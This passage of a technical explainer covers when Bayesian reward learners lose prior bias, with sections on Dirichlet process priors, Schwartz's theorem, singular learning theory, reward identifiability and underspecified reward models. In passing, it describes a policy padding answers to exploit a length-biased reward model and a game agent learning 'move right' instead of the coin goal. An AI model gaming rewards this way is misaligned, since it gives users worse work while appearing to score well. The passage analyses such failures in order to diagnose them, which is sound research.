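The strength α is therefore the number of observations the guess counts for. If α is fixed at 100, the weight on H after N observations is 1/(1 + N/100), which equals the bias remaining in the length example.

Now suppose the learner is unsure how far to trust H and puts a prior on α as well. This seems more open-minded, but it goes wrong because of a technical property of Dirichlet processes. Every distribution drawn from one is discrete, meaning that it puts all its probability on separate points, so repeated observations should sometimes coincide exactly. After j different values, the model gives probability α/(α + j) to the next value being new, and otherwise it expects a repeat. The probability that N observations are all different is the product of these terms:

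α/α × α/(α + 1) × … × α/(α + N − 1)

The probability that ten observations contain no ties is about 1 in 3.6 million if α = 1, 3% if α = 10 and 65% if α = 100. Real data from a continuous distribution never contain ties, so they always favour a larger α. The learner therefore trusts H more and more, although the absence of ties has nothing to do with whether H is correct.

Only the prior on α limits this growth, and the outcome depends on how quickly that prior's tail falls. Take an exponential prior, with density proportional to e^(−cα), and write t for α/N. As N grows, the slope of the log likelihood in α approaches 1/t − ln(1 + 1/t). The log prior has a constant slope of −c. The two balance where

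1/t − ln(1 + 1/t) = c

This equation has one positive solution, which does not depend on N. The strength α therefore grows in proportion to the amount of data, and the weight on H settles at t/(1 + t).

| Rate c | Prior mean of α | t | Weight left on H for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 7% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 32% |
| 0.307 | 3.3 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.9 | 66% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 6.8 | 87% |

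With c = 1, the learner initially expects its guess to count as much as one observation. After a billion observations, it still gives the guess 32% of the weight, and its estimate of the average b is 0.32 when the truth is zero. Gamma priors also have exponential tails, so they have the same problem.

A prior with a lighter tail eventually gives the right answer. With a half-normal prior of scale σ, the most probable α grows like σ√N, so the weight on H falls like σ/√N. If σ = 1, that weight is about 1% after 10,000 observations. The prior's effect shrinks at the same rate as the random error here, whereas in the length example it eventually became negligible beside that error.

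If the prior on α has a heavy tail, more data makes the bias worse. Under a half-Cauchy prior, the most probable α is about N²/4, so the weight on H is roughly 96% after 100 observations and 99.6% after 1,000. The posterior converges to H, whatever the truth is. Yet if H covers the whole range of values, the light-tailed, exponential and heavy-tailed priors all give positive probability to every weak neighbourhood of the truth.

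A developer can detect this fault by plotting the estimated α against the number of observations, N. If α grows in proportion to N, or faster, the guess will never fade. One solution is to put an upper limit on α. Freedman and Diaconis showed in 1983 that this is enough for consistency. Linero suggests choosing α by how well the model predicts held-out data. Another option is a Dirichlet process mixture, which blurs each point into a small continuous distribution, so the model no longer predicts ties.

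### Schwartz's theorem

The failures above involve priors that support the truth only in the weak sense. A distribution is weakly close to the truth if it gives nearly the right averages for some finite collection of bounded continuous functions. The hypothesis that rules out the number 1,000 is very close to the truth in this sense, but its KL divergence from the truth is infinite because it gives probability zero to something that will happen. In Linero's example, every distribution the prior can produce has infinite KL divergence from the truth, because each one is discrete and gives continuous data probability zero.

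Schwartz's condition is that the truth lies in the prior's KL support. For every ε > 0, however small, the prior must satisfy

Π(hypotheses with KL divergence from the truth below ε) > 0

Her 1965 theorem covers independent observations. Under this condition, the posterior probability of a set A of wrong hypotheses falls to zero exponentially fast if statistical tests can separate A from the truth with uniformly small error rates.

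Choi and Ramamoorthi give a short proof. It divides the likelihood of each hypothesis by the likelihood of the truth and averages these ratios over the prior. The posterior probability of A is the average over A divided by the average over all hypotheses. After n observations, a hypothesis with divergence ε from the truth has a ratio of about e^(−nε). The prior gives some fixed positive probability to hypotheses with divergence at most ε, so the denominator cannot shrink much faster than e^(−nε). This holds for every positive ε, so the denominator shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The numerator shrinks at least as fast as e^(−nβ) for some fixed positive β, because the tests separate A from the truth. The posterior probability of A therefore tends to zero.

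The prior probability near the truth can be tiny, provided it is positive. Suppose hypotheses within a divergence of 0.001 from the truth have a total prior probability of 10^(−50), and all the rest have divergences of at least 0.011. The natural log of 10^50 is about 115, and each observation raises the log odds of the good hypotheses by roughly 0.01, so they catch up after about 11,500 observations. Under Freedman's priors, the good hypotheses never catch up because they approximate the truth only in the weak sense.

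KL support alone guarantees that the posterior concentrates on every weak neighbourhood of the truth. It does not guarantee that the learner's probabilities become nearly right for all events at once (convergence in L1 distance), which a developer may also want. There may be infinitely many irregular hypotheses that fit the observed points closely but are wrong everywhere else, and no single test excludes them all. Stephen Walker's extra condition for L1 convergence is that countably many sets of small diameter cover the whole space and the square roots of their prior probabilities have a finite sum. In practice, the prior has to give very little probability to very complicated hypotheses.

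Schwartz's condition is sufficient for consistency but not necessary. Kleijn gives the example of data spread over an interval of width 1 whose position is unknown. Moving the interval slightly leaves some possible data outside it, so the divergence is infinite and no prior satisfies the condition. The posterior is consistent anyway.

KL support is fairly easy to achieve for preference comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the KL divergence for one comparison is at most one eighth of the squared error in the reward difference. If a reward function is within 0.1 of the truth for every response, its reward differences are off by at most 0.2, and the divergence is at most 0.005. A prior therefore has KL support if it gives positive probability to the reward functions within a given distance of the truth for every response, however small that positive distance is.

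### How fast Gaussian process priors learn

A Gaussian process is a common prior that meets this standard. It is a random function whose values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution, usually with higher correlation between values at closer points. Its uniform support includes every continuous function on a bounded region, given the usual choices of correlation.

Consistency says nothing about speed, which statisticians measure by the contraction rate: the distance from the truth within which nearly all the posterior probability lies after n observations. Aad van der Vaart and Harry van Zanten worked out these rates for Gaussian process priors in 2008, including for data with two possible outcomes. The central requirement is that the prior gives a probability of at least about e^(−nε²) to functions within ε of the truth. The smallest ε that satisfies it, given n, sets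 the rate. If the true function has smoothness s (roughly the number of derivatives it has), typical functions from the prior have smoothness a, and the inputs have d dimensions, the rate is

n^(−min(a, s)/(2a + d))

The error shrinks at the best possible rate, n^(−s/(2s + d)), when a = s. With one input (d = 1) and a smoothness of s = 2, the error falls like n^(−2/5), so cutting it to a tenth takes about 316 times as much data, compared with 100 times for a model with a few parameters. At the same smoothness, it takes ten million times as much data with ten inputs and 10^52 times as much with a hundred.

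A poor choice of prior makes learning slower still. Suppose there is one input and the true function has smoothness 1, but the prior is set for smoothness 2. The rate is then n^(−1/5), so cutting the error tenfold takes 100,000 times as much data, compared with 1,000 times for a prior that matches the truth. The bias still fades because the support is wide enough, but the mismatch requires more and more extra data as the target error shrinks. Van der Vaart and van Zanten later showed that putting a suitable prior on the scale of the process recovers nearly the best rate without knowing s in advance.

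### Rewards for open-ended text

The number of possible texts is finite if we set a maximum length. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or word fragments) and a limit of 1,000 tokens allow about 10^5000 texts. In principle, a learner could treat each pair of texts as a separate coin, and any prior that gave positive probability to all the possibilities would be consistent. In practice, almost every pair it sees will be new, so it has to rely on its prior to generalise from one response to another. Diaconis and Freedman expected the failures they proved for infinite samples to appear in large finite samples too when there are many parameters.

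How well the theorems apply to text depends mainly on how the learner represents a response. If the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, such as accuracy and length, the finite-dimensional results apply. If it is a Gaussian process over a hundred unrelated features, the bias will fade in theory, but not with any realistic amount of data. Real preferences may depend on far fewer features, and a learner that finds them can do much better than the worst case. A prior under which similar responses tend to have similar rewards also needs a sensible measure of similarity, because two answers that differ by the word "not" may be almost identical as text but have opposite values.

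Linero's problem could arise if a developer modelled many raters at once. A natural design, with the same structure as Linero's original case, would give each rater a separate distribution of values, draw all of these distributions from a Dirichlet process around a shared guess, and learn the strength α from the data. If the values are continuous, the absence of ties would again push each rater's estimate towards the shared guess, so the learner would underestimate how much people differ.

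Natural priors can also fail where a simple calculation succeeds. *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models* (Ritov, Bickel and colleagues, 2012) analyses a survey in which different people have different, known chances of responding. To apply this to chatbot feedback, suppose half the users rate an answer with probability 3/4 and the other half with probability 1/4, in a pattern so fine that the learner never sees two users from the same small group. In one world, every user has a 5/8 chance of liking the answer. In another, each user's chance of liking it equals their chance of rating it. In both worlds 5/8 of the ratings are positive, but the approval rate among all users is 5/8 in the first and 1/2 in the second.

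A Bayesian whose prior about approval ignores the response rates cannot tell these worlds apart, because the response rates drop out of the likelihood for approval. A standard survey estimator distinguishes them by dividing each positive rating by that user's probability of responding and averaging over all users, including those who gave no rating. Ritov and colleagues show that a Bayesian can match this with a prior designed for the purpose, but no one would choose that prior to describe their beliefs. If approval varied smoothly between similar users, an ordinary prior would also work.

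*Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2018) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about a learner estimating the mean of a quantity between 0 and 1. Priors can agree on any finite number of the distribution's moments (its mean, its mean square and so on) and still put the posterior estimate almost anywhere from 0 to 1. This holds for any number of observations, if the measurements are precise enough. One example has a single observation at 0.5 and two models that agree almost everywhere. In the second model, nearly all the hypotheses have a tiny gap around 0.5, which makes the observation almost impossible. Only the hypotheses with a mean close to 1 lack the gap, so the estimate jumps from 1/2 in the first model to nearly 1 in the second.

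The second model depends on knowing where the observation will fall. Owhadi and colleagues reply that every worst-case analysis of priors depends on this, and that the number of such bad directions grows with the data. Their reply is a fair defence of the method, but the brittleness result does not show that a prior fixed in advance will fail. If that prior has KL support, Schwartz's theorem still applies. The result is better read as a warning that two priors are not interchangeable just because they agree on a few summary statistics.

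### Large networks and the cost of complexity

The finite-dimensional theorems do not apply to neural networks, even though a network has a finite number of weights, because many different settings of the weights compute the same function. The weights are therefore not identifiable, and in some directions the data carry no information about them. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models of this type. Its results concern Bayesian posteriors over the weights, and whether gradient descent behaves similarly is a separate question.

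The theory measures the complexity of a solution by its learning coefficient, λ. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, defines λ through volume, the total prior probability of all weight settings whose loss is within ε of the best. As ε shrinks, this volume falls approximately like ε^λ, sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor, so a small λ means that good settings are plentiful. In an ordinary model with d parameters, λ = d/2. If a model has two weights a and b, and its excess loss is a²b², every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is optimal, and λ is 1/2 instead of 1.

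With n observations, the data can distinguish losses that differ by about 1/n. The settings that survive make up a share of the prior of about n^(−λ), and the negative log of this share is λ ln n. Adding the cost of fitting the data badly gives Watanabe's formula for the free energy of a region of weights:

free energy ≈ n × loss + λ ln n

The posterior favours the region with the lowest free energy. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply the formula to a choice between a simple solution that misrepresents human values and a complex one that captures them. The complex solution has a lower loss, but the posterior prefers the simple one as long as

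n / ln n < (difference in λ) / (difference in loss)

Suppose the loss differs by 0.001 and λ by 50. The right-hand side is then 50,000, and the simpler, worse solution wins until about 670,000 examples. A reward model would produce a loss difference of 0.001 if it were right about length on all but one comparison in 120, and on that one predicted that people choose the longer answer 73% of the time when they actually choose it 50%. If the loss difference were 0.0001, the simpler solution would win until about 7.9 million examples.

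| Examples | Log odds in favour of the simpler solution |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 451 |
| 50,000 | 491 |
| 650,000 | 19 |
| 670,000 | about 0 |
| 690,000 | −18 |

The bias in this table disappears abruptly, whereas the one in the length example faded gradually. The preference for the simple, wrong solution grows over the first 50,000 examples. It then weakens, but the posterior stays almost entirely on that solution until shortly before the crossing. Between 650,000 and 690,000 examples, the odds go from about 200 million to one in its favour to more than 50 million to one against. If the complex solution is exactly right, random variation would move the crossing by about 40,000 examples in either direction.

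*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) describes such jumps as phase transitions, each with its own critical sample size, and finds them in a small model. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) notes that these transitions make it hard to diagnose whether learning has gone wrong. A developer who plots the bias against the amount of data may see a long flat line and conclude that the bias is permanent, when more data would remove it.

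Comparing learners with different priors would not reveal the problem either. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which extends the free energy formula to reinforcement learning, points out that the prior affects only terms that stay constant as n grows. In the worked example, making the prior a million times more favourable to the complex solution would make the crossing happen only about 15,000 examples earlier. Two learners with the same network and moderately different priors would agree closely throughout, and both would be wrong for most of that time. The constant terms matter more when data are scarce, and they may be large in a network with millions of weights.

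In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) observed a similar change during training. They trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters to infer a linear rule from a few noisy examples and predict the next value. Each run drew its rules from a fixed set, and the size of the set varied between runs. When the set was of intermediate size, the networks first approached a general method that works for any rule, then specialised in the rules they had been trained on. Specialising lowered the training loss but worsened predictions for new rules. Carroll and colleagues attribute the change to a shift in the balance between loss and complexity. Here the simpler solution generalised better, so a preference for simplicity is not always a harmful bias.

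If two solutions have exactly the same loss, the first term of the formula cancels, and the log odds in favour of the simpler solution equal the difference in λ times ln n. These odds grow without limit as n increases. With a difference of 50, each doubling of the data multiplies the odds by about 10^15. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for programs that fit the data equally well.

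Levine stresses that nothing in the theory guarantees that the simpler solution is the intended one. In Levine's example, a game-playing agent learned to collect a coin at the right-hand end of every level. "Move right" and "go to the coin" earned the same score in training, and moving the coin revealed that the agent had learned to move right. The same could happen with answer length. If the longer answer were also the more accurate one in every training pair, a reward for length could fit the choices as well as a reward for accuracy. Length is easier to compute, so a network might well represent it more simply, and every further pair of that kind would then strengthen the preference for length.

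## Finding the parts of a reward that the data cannot reveal

The third check is whether the data can identify the disputed part of the reward. When length and accuracy always go together, it cannot, and more data of the same kind will not help. A prior can pass the first two checks and still fail this one. The failure is easy to miss because the learner fits its data perfectly and predicts new data of the same kind as well as any other learner.

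### Why a flat likelihood preserves the prior

Split the unknown quantities into a part φ that affects the probability of the data and a part ψ that does not. Bayes' rule gives

p(φ, ψ | data) ∝ p(φ) × p(ψ | φ) × L(φ)

The likelihood L does not involve ψ, so for any number of observations

p(ψ | φ, data) = p(ψ | φ)

For any given value of φ, the data never change the learner's beliefs about ψ. Its overall beliefs about ψ can shift if the prior linked ψ to φ, but they stop shifting once the data have determined φ.

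In the length example, the reward is a × accuracy + b × length, and the true values are a = 1 and b = 0. Suppose that in every pair, one answer is both one unit more accurate and one unit longer. The difference in reward is then a + b, so the comparisons provide information only about that sum. Suppose also that the learner has independent normal priors with variance 0.04, centred on a = 0 and b = 1, so it starts out believing that people care about length and not accuracy. It predicts that people will choose the longer, more accurate answer 73% of the time, which is correct. After a million comparisons, its expected estimates are still a = 0 and b = 1. Its standard deviation for b falls from 0.20 to 0.14 as the data rule out values of a and b that do not add up to 1, but it falls no further.

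A learner that starts with the right value for accuracy can lose it. If the prior means are a = 1 and b = 1, the learner overestimates the sum by 1. With equal variances, the update takes half the excess from each, so the estimates settle at 0.5 and 0.5. For about the first hundred comparisons, the bias in b seems to be fading normally, but it never falls below 0.5, and the learner now undervalues accuracy.

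Return to the prior means of 0 and 1, and let one pair in 100 differ in length alone. These pairs measure b directly, while the other 99% keep a + b close to 1. The learner can therefore lower b only by raising a by the same amount, and both priors count against that. Each prior has a weight of 25, so k length-only comparisons leave a bias of

50 / (50 + 0.25k) = 1 / (1 + k/200)

Half the bias remains after 200 length-only comparisons, which means about 20,000 pairs in all. In the original example, it took 100.

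| Share of pairs that vary length alone | Pairs needed to halve the bias | Pairs needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 900 |
| 50% | 320 | 3,500 |
| 10% | 1,950 | 18,000 |
| 1% | 20,000 | 180,000 |
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 1.8 million |
| 0% | never | never |

At a share of 0.1%, a sixth of the bias would remain even after a million pairs. A data set whose pairs rarely set one value against another has the same weakness.

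For a linear reward model, a developer can check which combinations of weights the pairs cannot measure before paying any raters. For each pair, the developer takes the difference in each feature and multiplies the differences together two at a time, including each difference with itself. Averaging these products over all pairs gives a matrix, and any eigenvector with an eigenvalue of zero is a combination of weights that the pairs cannot measure. If accuracy and length always differ by one unit together, every entry of the matrix is 1 and the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The eigenvalue of 0 corresponds to raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount. If one pair in 100 instead differs by one unit in length alone, that eigenvalue rises to only 0.005.

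### What each kind of data leaves undetermined

Better pairs can separate accuracy from length, but some ambiguities are inherent in the type of data. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that in the Bradley-Terry model, adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt doesn't change the probability of any choice. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, so the constant cancels. The comparisons can show that one poem is better than another, but not whether the best poem is worth more than the best recipe.

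Tasks with several steps leave more room for ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, consider an agent that moves between states. It receives a reward R(s, a, s′) for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. Earlier work had shown that the best behaviour stays the same under potential shaping, which replaces a reward R₁ with

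R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ is any function of the state that equals zero once the task is over. Suppose an assistant writes a draft and then finishes it, with γ = 0.9. Let Φ be 10 in the draft state and zero elsewhere. The new reward adds 9 for producing the draft and subtracts 10 for finishing it. The subtraction comes one step later, so its discounted value is also 9 and the total is unchanged. Someone reading the new reward might conclude that people like drafts and dislike finished work, and no comparison between complete attempts could show that this is wrong. In a task with only one step, potential shaping adds a constant for each prompt.

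Skalse and colleagues identified exactly which changes to a reward leave each type of data the same, assuming unlimited data and a correct model of how people produce it. A trajectory is a whole sequence of states and actions, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions.

| Data | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| Noisy choices between fragments of trajectories | Changes to the rewards for impossible transitions |
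| Noisy choices between complete trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state; changes to the rewards for unreachable transitions |
| Choices between lotteries over complete trajectories | The same changes as for noisy choices between complete trajectories, and multiplying every reward by a positive constant |
| Policy of a noisily rational expert | Any potential shaping; moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its expected value |
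| Policy of a perfect expert | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |

Noise makes comparisons more informative. If a person always picks the better option, their choices don't show whether it is better by one unit or by ten. But when choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, mistakes become rarer as the difference in value grows, so their frequency reveals the size of that difference. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each pair many times.

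### When a new environment exposes the ambiguity

An ambiguity does no harm if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. For example, adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change the ranking of those answers. But the constant matters if a developer combines several reward models by taking the lowest score, because that score may come from whichever model happens to have the lowest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues removed this ambiguity by adding a small penalty that pulls the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero.

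By the same test, most of the data sources Skalse and colleagues examined are enough to find an optimal policy in the environment that produced the data. Noiseless comparisons are an exception when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose people always choose a good outcome over a fair one and a fair one over a bad one. Rewards of 10, 1 and 0 fit these choices, and so do 10, 9 and 0. A coin toss between the good and bad outcomes is worth 5 on average under both sets, so it is better than the fair outcome under the first set and worse under the second.

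Changing the environment can turn a harmless ambiguity into a serious one. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability, and both are worth 1. A learner that sees only an expert's choice of actions might infer rewards of 101 for X and −99 for Y, since the average is still 1. If the action leads to X 60% of the time in deployment, the learner values it at 21. Direct comparisons between X and Y would expose the error. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities of outcomes differ between the two environments, one can choose any expected value for the action and find a reward that produces it while fitting the training data perfectly. The proof assumes that the reward can depend on the outcome as well as the action, and that the data reveal only expected values.

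Preference optimisation creates a new environment of this kind, because it trains a language model to produce answers unlike those in the comparisons. With a = 0 and b = 1, the learner in the length example ranks every training pair correctly. But the language model can gain three units of reward by adding three units of padding, without making the answer more accurate.

Skalse and colleagues show that combining two types of data leaves less ambiguity about the reward than using either alone, provided each determines something the other leaves open. Within a single environment, however, most of the data sources they studied leave similar things undetermined, so they recommend collecting data from several environments. In a 2025 thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse concludes that, except possibly in very narrow domains, some ambiguity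 will always remain when a learner infers preferences from behaviour, because people can do the same thing for different reasons.

### Separating preferences from irrationality

These results assume that the learner knows how people turn preferences into choices. Without that knowledge, the ambiguity becomes almost total. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a planner, the mixture of reasoning and bias that turns the reward into behaviour. Even a learner that knows exactly what the person would do in every situation cannot rule out any reward function, because each one fits the behaviour when combined with a suitable planner, such as one that ignores the reward and does whatever the person does. An assistant acting on this information alone cannot guarantee a small loss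 by being cautious. Whatever it does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

A version of this problem appears in the Bradley-Terry model if the learner also has to work out how rational its raters are. Suppose the chance of choosing an answer is

1 / (1 + exp(−β × lead in reward))

where β measures rationality and a negative β means that the person tends to choose what they like less. A rater with β = 1 who likes length makes exactly the same choices, with the same frequencies, as a rater with β = −1 who dislikes it to the same degree. When length is the only difference, the comparisons determine β × b and neither factor separately.

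The natural remedy is to favour simple explanations, as Occam's razor recommends. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour also generate it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Yet a few lines of code can turn a description of the behaviour into any of these absurd pairs:

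- a planner that ignores rewards and copies the person, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and zero for anything else
- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and zero for anything else

A simplicity prior therefore gives these pairs about as much probability as any explanation can have. It also fails to rule out the opposite of the true reward, because reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour the same. If the reversal adds ten bits to the program, the prior odds in favour of the true pair are about 1,000 to 1, and observing more behaviour doesn't improve them. The number of bits depends on the programming language.

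Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account of human values is probably much more complex than the absurd pairs, because it has to describe biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This claim is a conjecture, and the weakest part of their case. Human values could be extremely complex and still belong to the shortest program that generates human behaviour. A similar argument would suggest that simplicity cannot separate the laws of physics from the initial state of the universe, a conclusion many scientists would reject. But the problem of reversed signs remains even if the conjecture is false.

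Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions, which are assumptions about values or rationality that observation alone cannot supply. People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being foolish, so they must share some such assumptions. A developer who sets β to 1 is also making one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tries two weaker assumptions. The first is that the learner knows people's rewards for some tasks, so it can learn their planner from those tasks and apply it to tasks with unknown rewards. The second is that people are close to optimal, so the learner starts with an optimal planner, far from the reversed solution, and then adjusts planner and reward together.

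Watching people in many environments helps if they always act optimally, because each environment rules out more rewards. It does not solve the problem when people are irrational in unknown ways, since a planner can include a different mistake for every environment. Asking people about their own biases is not a complete answer either, because their replies can vary with details as trivial as the order of the questions.

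Another option is to examine how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a strong hand in a poker game against Bob, who has been betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and think that her cards are better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. These two reward functions are exact opposites, but her reasoning would start from her cards in the first case and from Bob's behaviour in the second. Inspecting that reasoning would show which reward function she has, provided that the inspector could tell what each part of it referred to, which is itself a hard problem for a human brain.

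### When the meaning of the evidence is uncertain

Disagreements between learners can last even when the learners know something about human irrationality. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) studies people who see the same endless series of signals but are unsure how they relate to the truth.

Suppose two learners want to know whether people value length, and they watch raters choose between equally accurate answers. If the learners knew that the longer answer would win 73% of the time if people valued length and 50% if they did not, every choice would change the odds, and the evidence would grow without limit. Now suppose they are unsure of these rates, since raters might choose long answers because they look thorough. Each learner has a probability density over the long-run rate ρ for each case. Unlimited data reveal ρ but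 nothing more, and the odds converge to

prior odds × (density at ρ if people value length) / (density at ρ if they do not)

If the longer answer wins 60% of the time, and under both learners' assumptions that rate is twice as likely if people value length as if they don't, even infinitely many comparisons only double each learner's odds that people value length. A learner that started with a probability of 1/3 ends at 1/2, and one that started at 2/3 ends at 4/5.

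This is consistent with the Blackwell-Dubins theorem, which concerns forecasts of the data. Both learners come to expect the longer answer to win 60% of the time, but the probabilities they assign to people valuing length remain 30 percentage points apart. A developer who uses two learners with different priors to check whether a bias is fading should therefore compare their reward estimates as well as their predictions.

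Acemoglu and colleagues show that a tiny doubt about whether signals are informative can cause a large disagreement. In their example, two people start with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 that a claim is true. Each is almost certain that the signals are correct at a particular rate, say 70% for one person and 71% for the other, but leaves a small chance that they are worthless. If the signals turn out to be correct 70% of the time, the first person becomes almost sure of the truth. The second, who expected 71%, decides that the signals are worthless and goes back to the prior. As the doubt shrinks towards zero, each person becomes certain that they will learn the truth and that the other will not, and their final probabilities differ by at least 1/3.

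Such a disagreement can survive as the doubt disappears if the probability each person gives to a surprising rate falls off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, but not if it falls off quickly, as in a normal distribution. The disagreement can also go unnoticed for a long time, because when the doubt is small, the two people's beliefs draw close together and stay close for many observations before they separate. The 2006 version of the paper, *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, proves that for some pairs of priors, the two people are certain to end up further apart after seeing the same evidence than they were at the start.

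Saving memory can cause lasting errors too. *Dimensionality and Disagreement* (Loh and Phelan, 2017) considers a learner that plays several slot machines at once and sees only the total number of wins. If two machines produce one win, the learner gives more credit to the machine it already thought was better. A full Bayesian learner would keep a probability for every combination of good and bad machines, which takes about a million numbers for 20 machines. Loh and Phelan's learner keeps only 20, one for each machine, so it loses track of how its beliefs about different machines depend on one another. If ambiguous results are common, it can become convinced of a wrong answer, and two such learners can disagree more as they see more of the same data. A reward learner that kept separate beliefs about the weights a and b would lose similar information, because the comparisons link the two weights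 through their sum.

### Reward models that agree only on familiar data

Training several copies of a neural reward model can show what the data leave undetermined, which is useful because the model has no short list of weights to inspect. Machine learning researchers call a training process underspecified when it produces models that perform equally well on data like the training data but differently on other data.

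Eisenstein and colleagues tested reward models for this. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes between 220 million and 3 billion parameters. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, giving 25 reward models per size for each task. When comparing summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models picked the one people preferred 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points.

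The differences appeared when the reward models chose the best of many new summaries. With 16 candidates, two of the largest models chose the same summary 57% of the time if they came from the same pretrained copy and 40% if they came from different ones. With 64 candidates, the figures were 43% and 26%. The summary that a model selected from 64 scored an average of 2.2 units above a random summary on that model, but only about 1.7 units above on models from other pretrained copies. All the models had learned from the same comparisons, so roughly a quarter of the apparent gain came from features that the comparisons had not determined. The gap did not close as the models grew, although even the largest was small by current standards. Preference optimisation increased the disagreement.

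Similar experiments on other language tasks support the link to pretraining. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) compares copies of the language model BERT that differ in their pretraining seed. On most ordinary test sets, the copies gave the same answer more than 90% of the time. But accuracy varied by nearly 20 percentage points across pretraining seeds on examples designed to defeat a common shortcut in judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) finds that the fine-tuning seed can also change how heavily a model relies on such shortcuts. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that researchers need stronger evidence to declare one model better than another, because two copies of the same model can differ significantly.

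Underspecification does not always cause a large spread in performance. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of data sets whose test data come from new places or groups, reports an average standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points on unfamiliar data and 2.0 on familiar data, excluding two data sets with naturally noisier measurements. The difference may be small because each data set has several training domains and a separate set of unfamiliar examples for choosing the final model. That would fit the theory, since varied data leave fewer directions undetermined.

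Agreement between copies of a reward model reveals less about what the data determine than disagreement does. Eisenstein and colleagues averaged the scores of five reward models from different pretrained copies and trained a chatbot on the result. About half of the chatbot's answers were lists, compared with 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. The comparisons gave little reason to favour lists, but the average and several of the individual models rewarded them. Summaries from a model trained on another such average doubled in length. Copies that share an architecture and similar pretraining text can generalise from the data in the same wrong way, so a developer who finds no disagreement still has to test the suspected feature directly.

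### Building comparisons that vary one feature

The direct test is to find comparisons in which only the suspected feature varies. For length, a developer can count the existing pairs whose answers are equally accurate but differ in length. If there are only a few, most of the evidence about b is mixed with evidence about a.

Another check is to look for a model that fits the same data without using a given feature, such as length. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a way to train a set of models that all fit one data set while relying on different features. If a model that ignores length predicts people's choices as well as one that rewards it, the data do not determine how much people value length.

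When suitable pairs are scarce, the developer can make them by padding or condensing an answer without changing its content, and then ask people which version they prefer. The labels have to come from people because scores from the existing reward model would show how large its bias is but could not correct it.

This usually takes far fewer comparisons than collecting more ordinary data. In the length example, once the sum a + b is known, about 1,800 length-only comparisons cut the bias to a tenth. Ordinary data in which one pair in 100 is length-only would require 180,000 pairs to do the same. If the two versions differ by two units of length instead of one, 450 comparisons are enough. The edits should vary, because padding can also make an answer less clear or more polite, and a single style of padding would tie length to a new feature.

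With 1,000 such pairs, the share of raters who choose the longer version has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. A result near 50% is good evidence that length has no effect on their choices. If raters choose the longer version clearly more often, they may value length for its own sake or mistake it for thoroughness, and these comparisons cannot show which.

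## When the learner's assumptions about people are wrong

The fourth check is whether the learner's assumption about how people choose is correct. If it is wrong, for example because raters mistake length for thoroughness, the prior usually still fades, but the estimate converges to whatever value makes the wrong assumption fit the data best.

### The closest available hypothesis

Call the true distribution of the data P₀. Each hypothesis θ predicts a distribution P_θ, and in a misspecified model none of these equals P₀. Bayes' rule still compares hypotheses by the probability they gave to the data. On average, one observation changes the log odds of θ₁ against θ₂ by

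D(P₀, P_θ₂) − D(P₀, P_θ₁)

where D is the KL divergence of a hypothesis from the truth. The hypothesis with the smaller divergence gains ground at a steady rate, however wrong it is.

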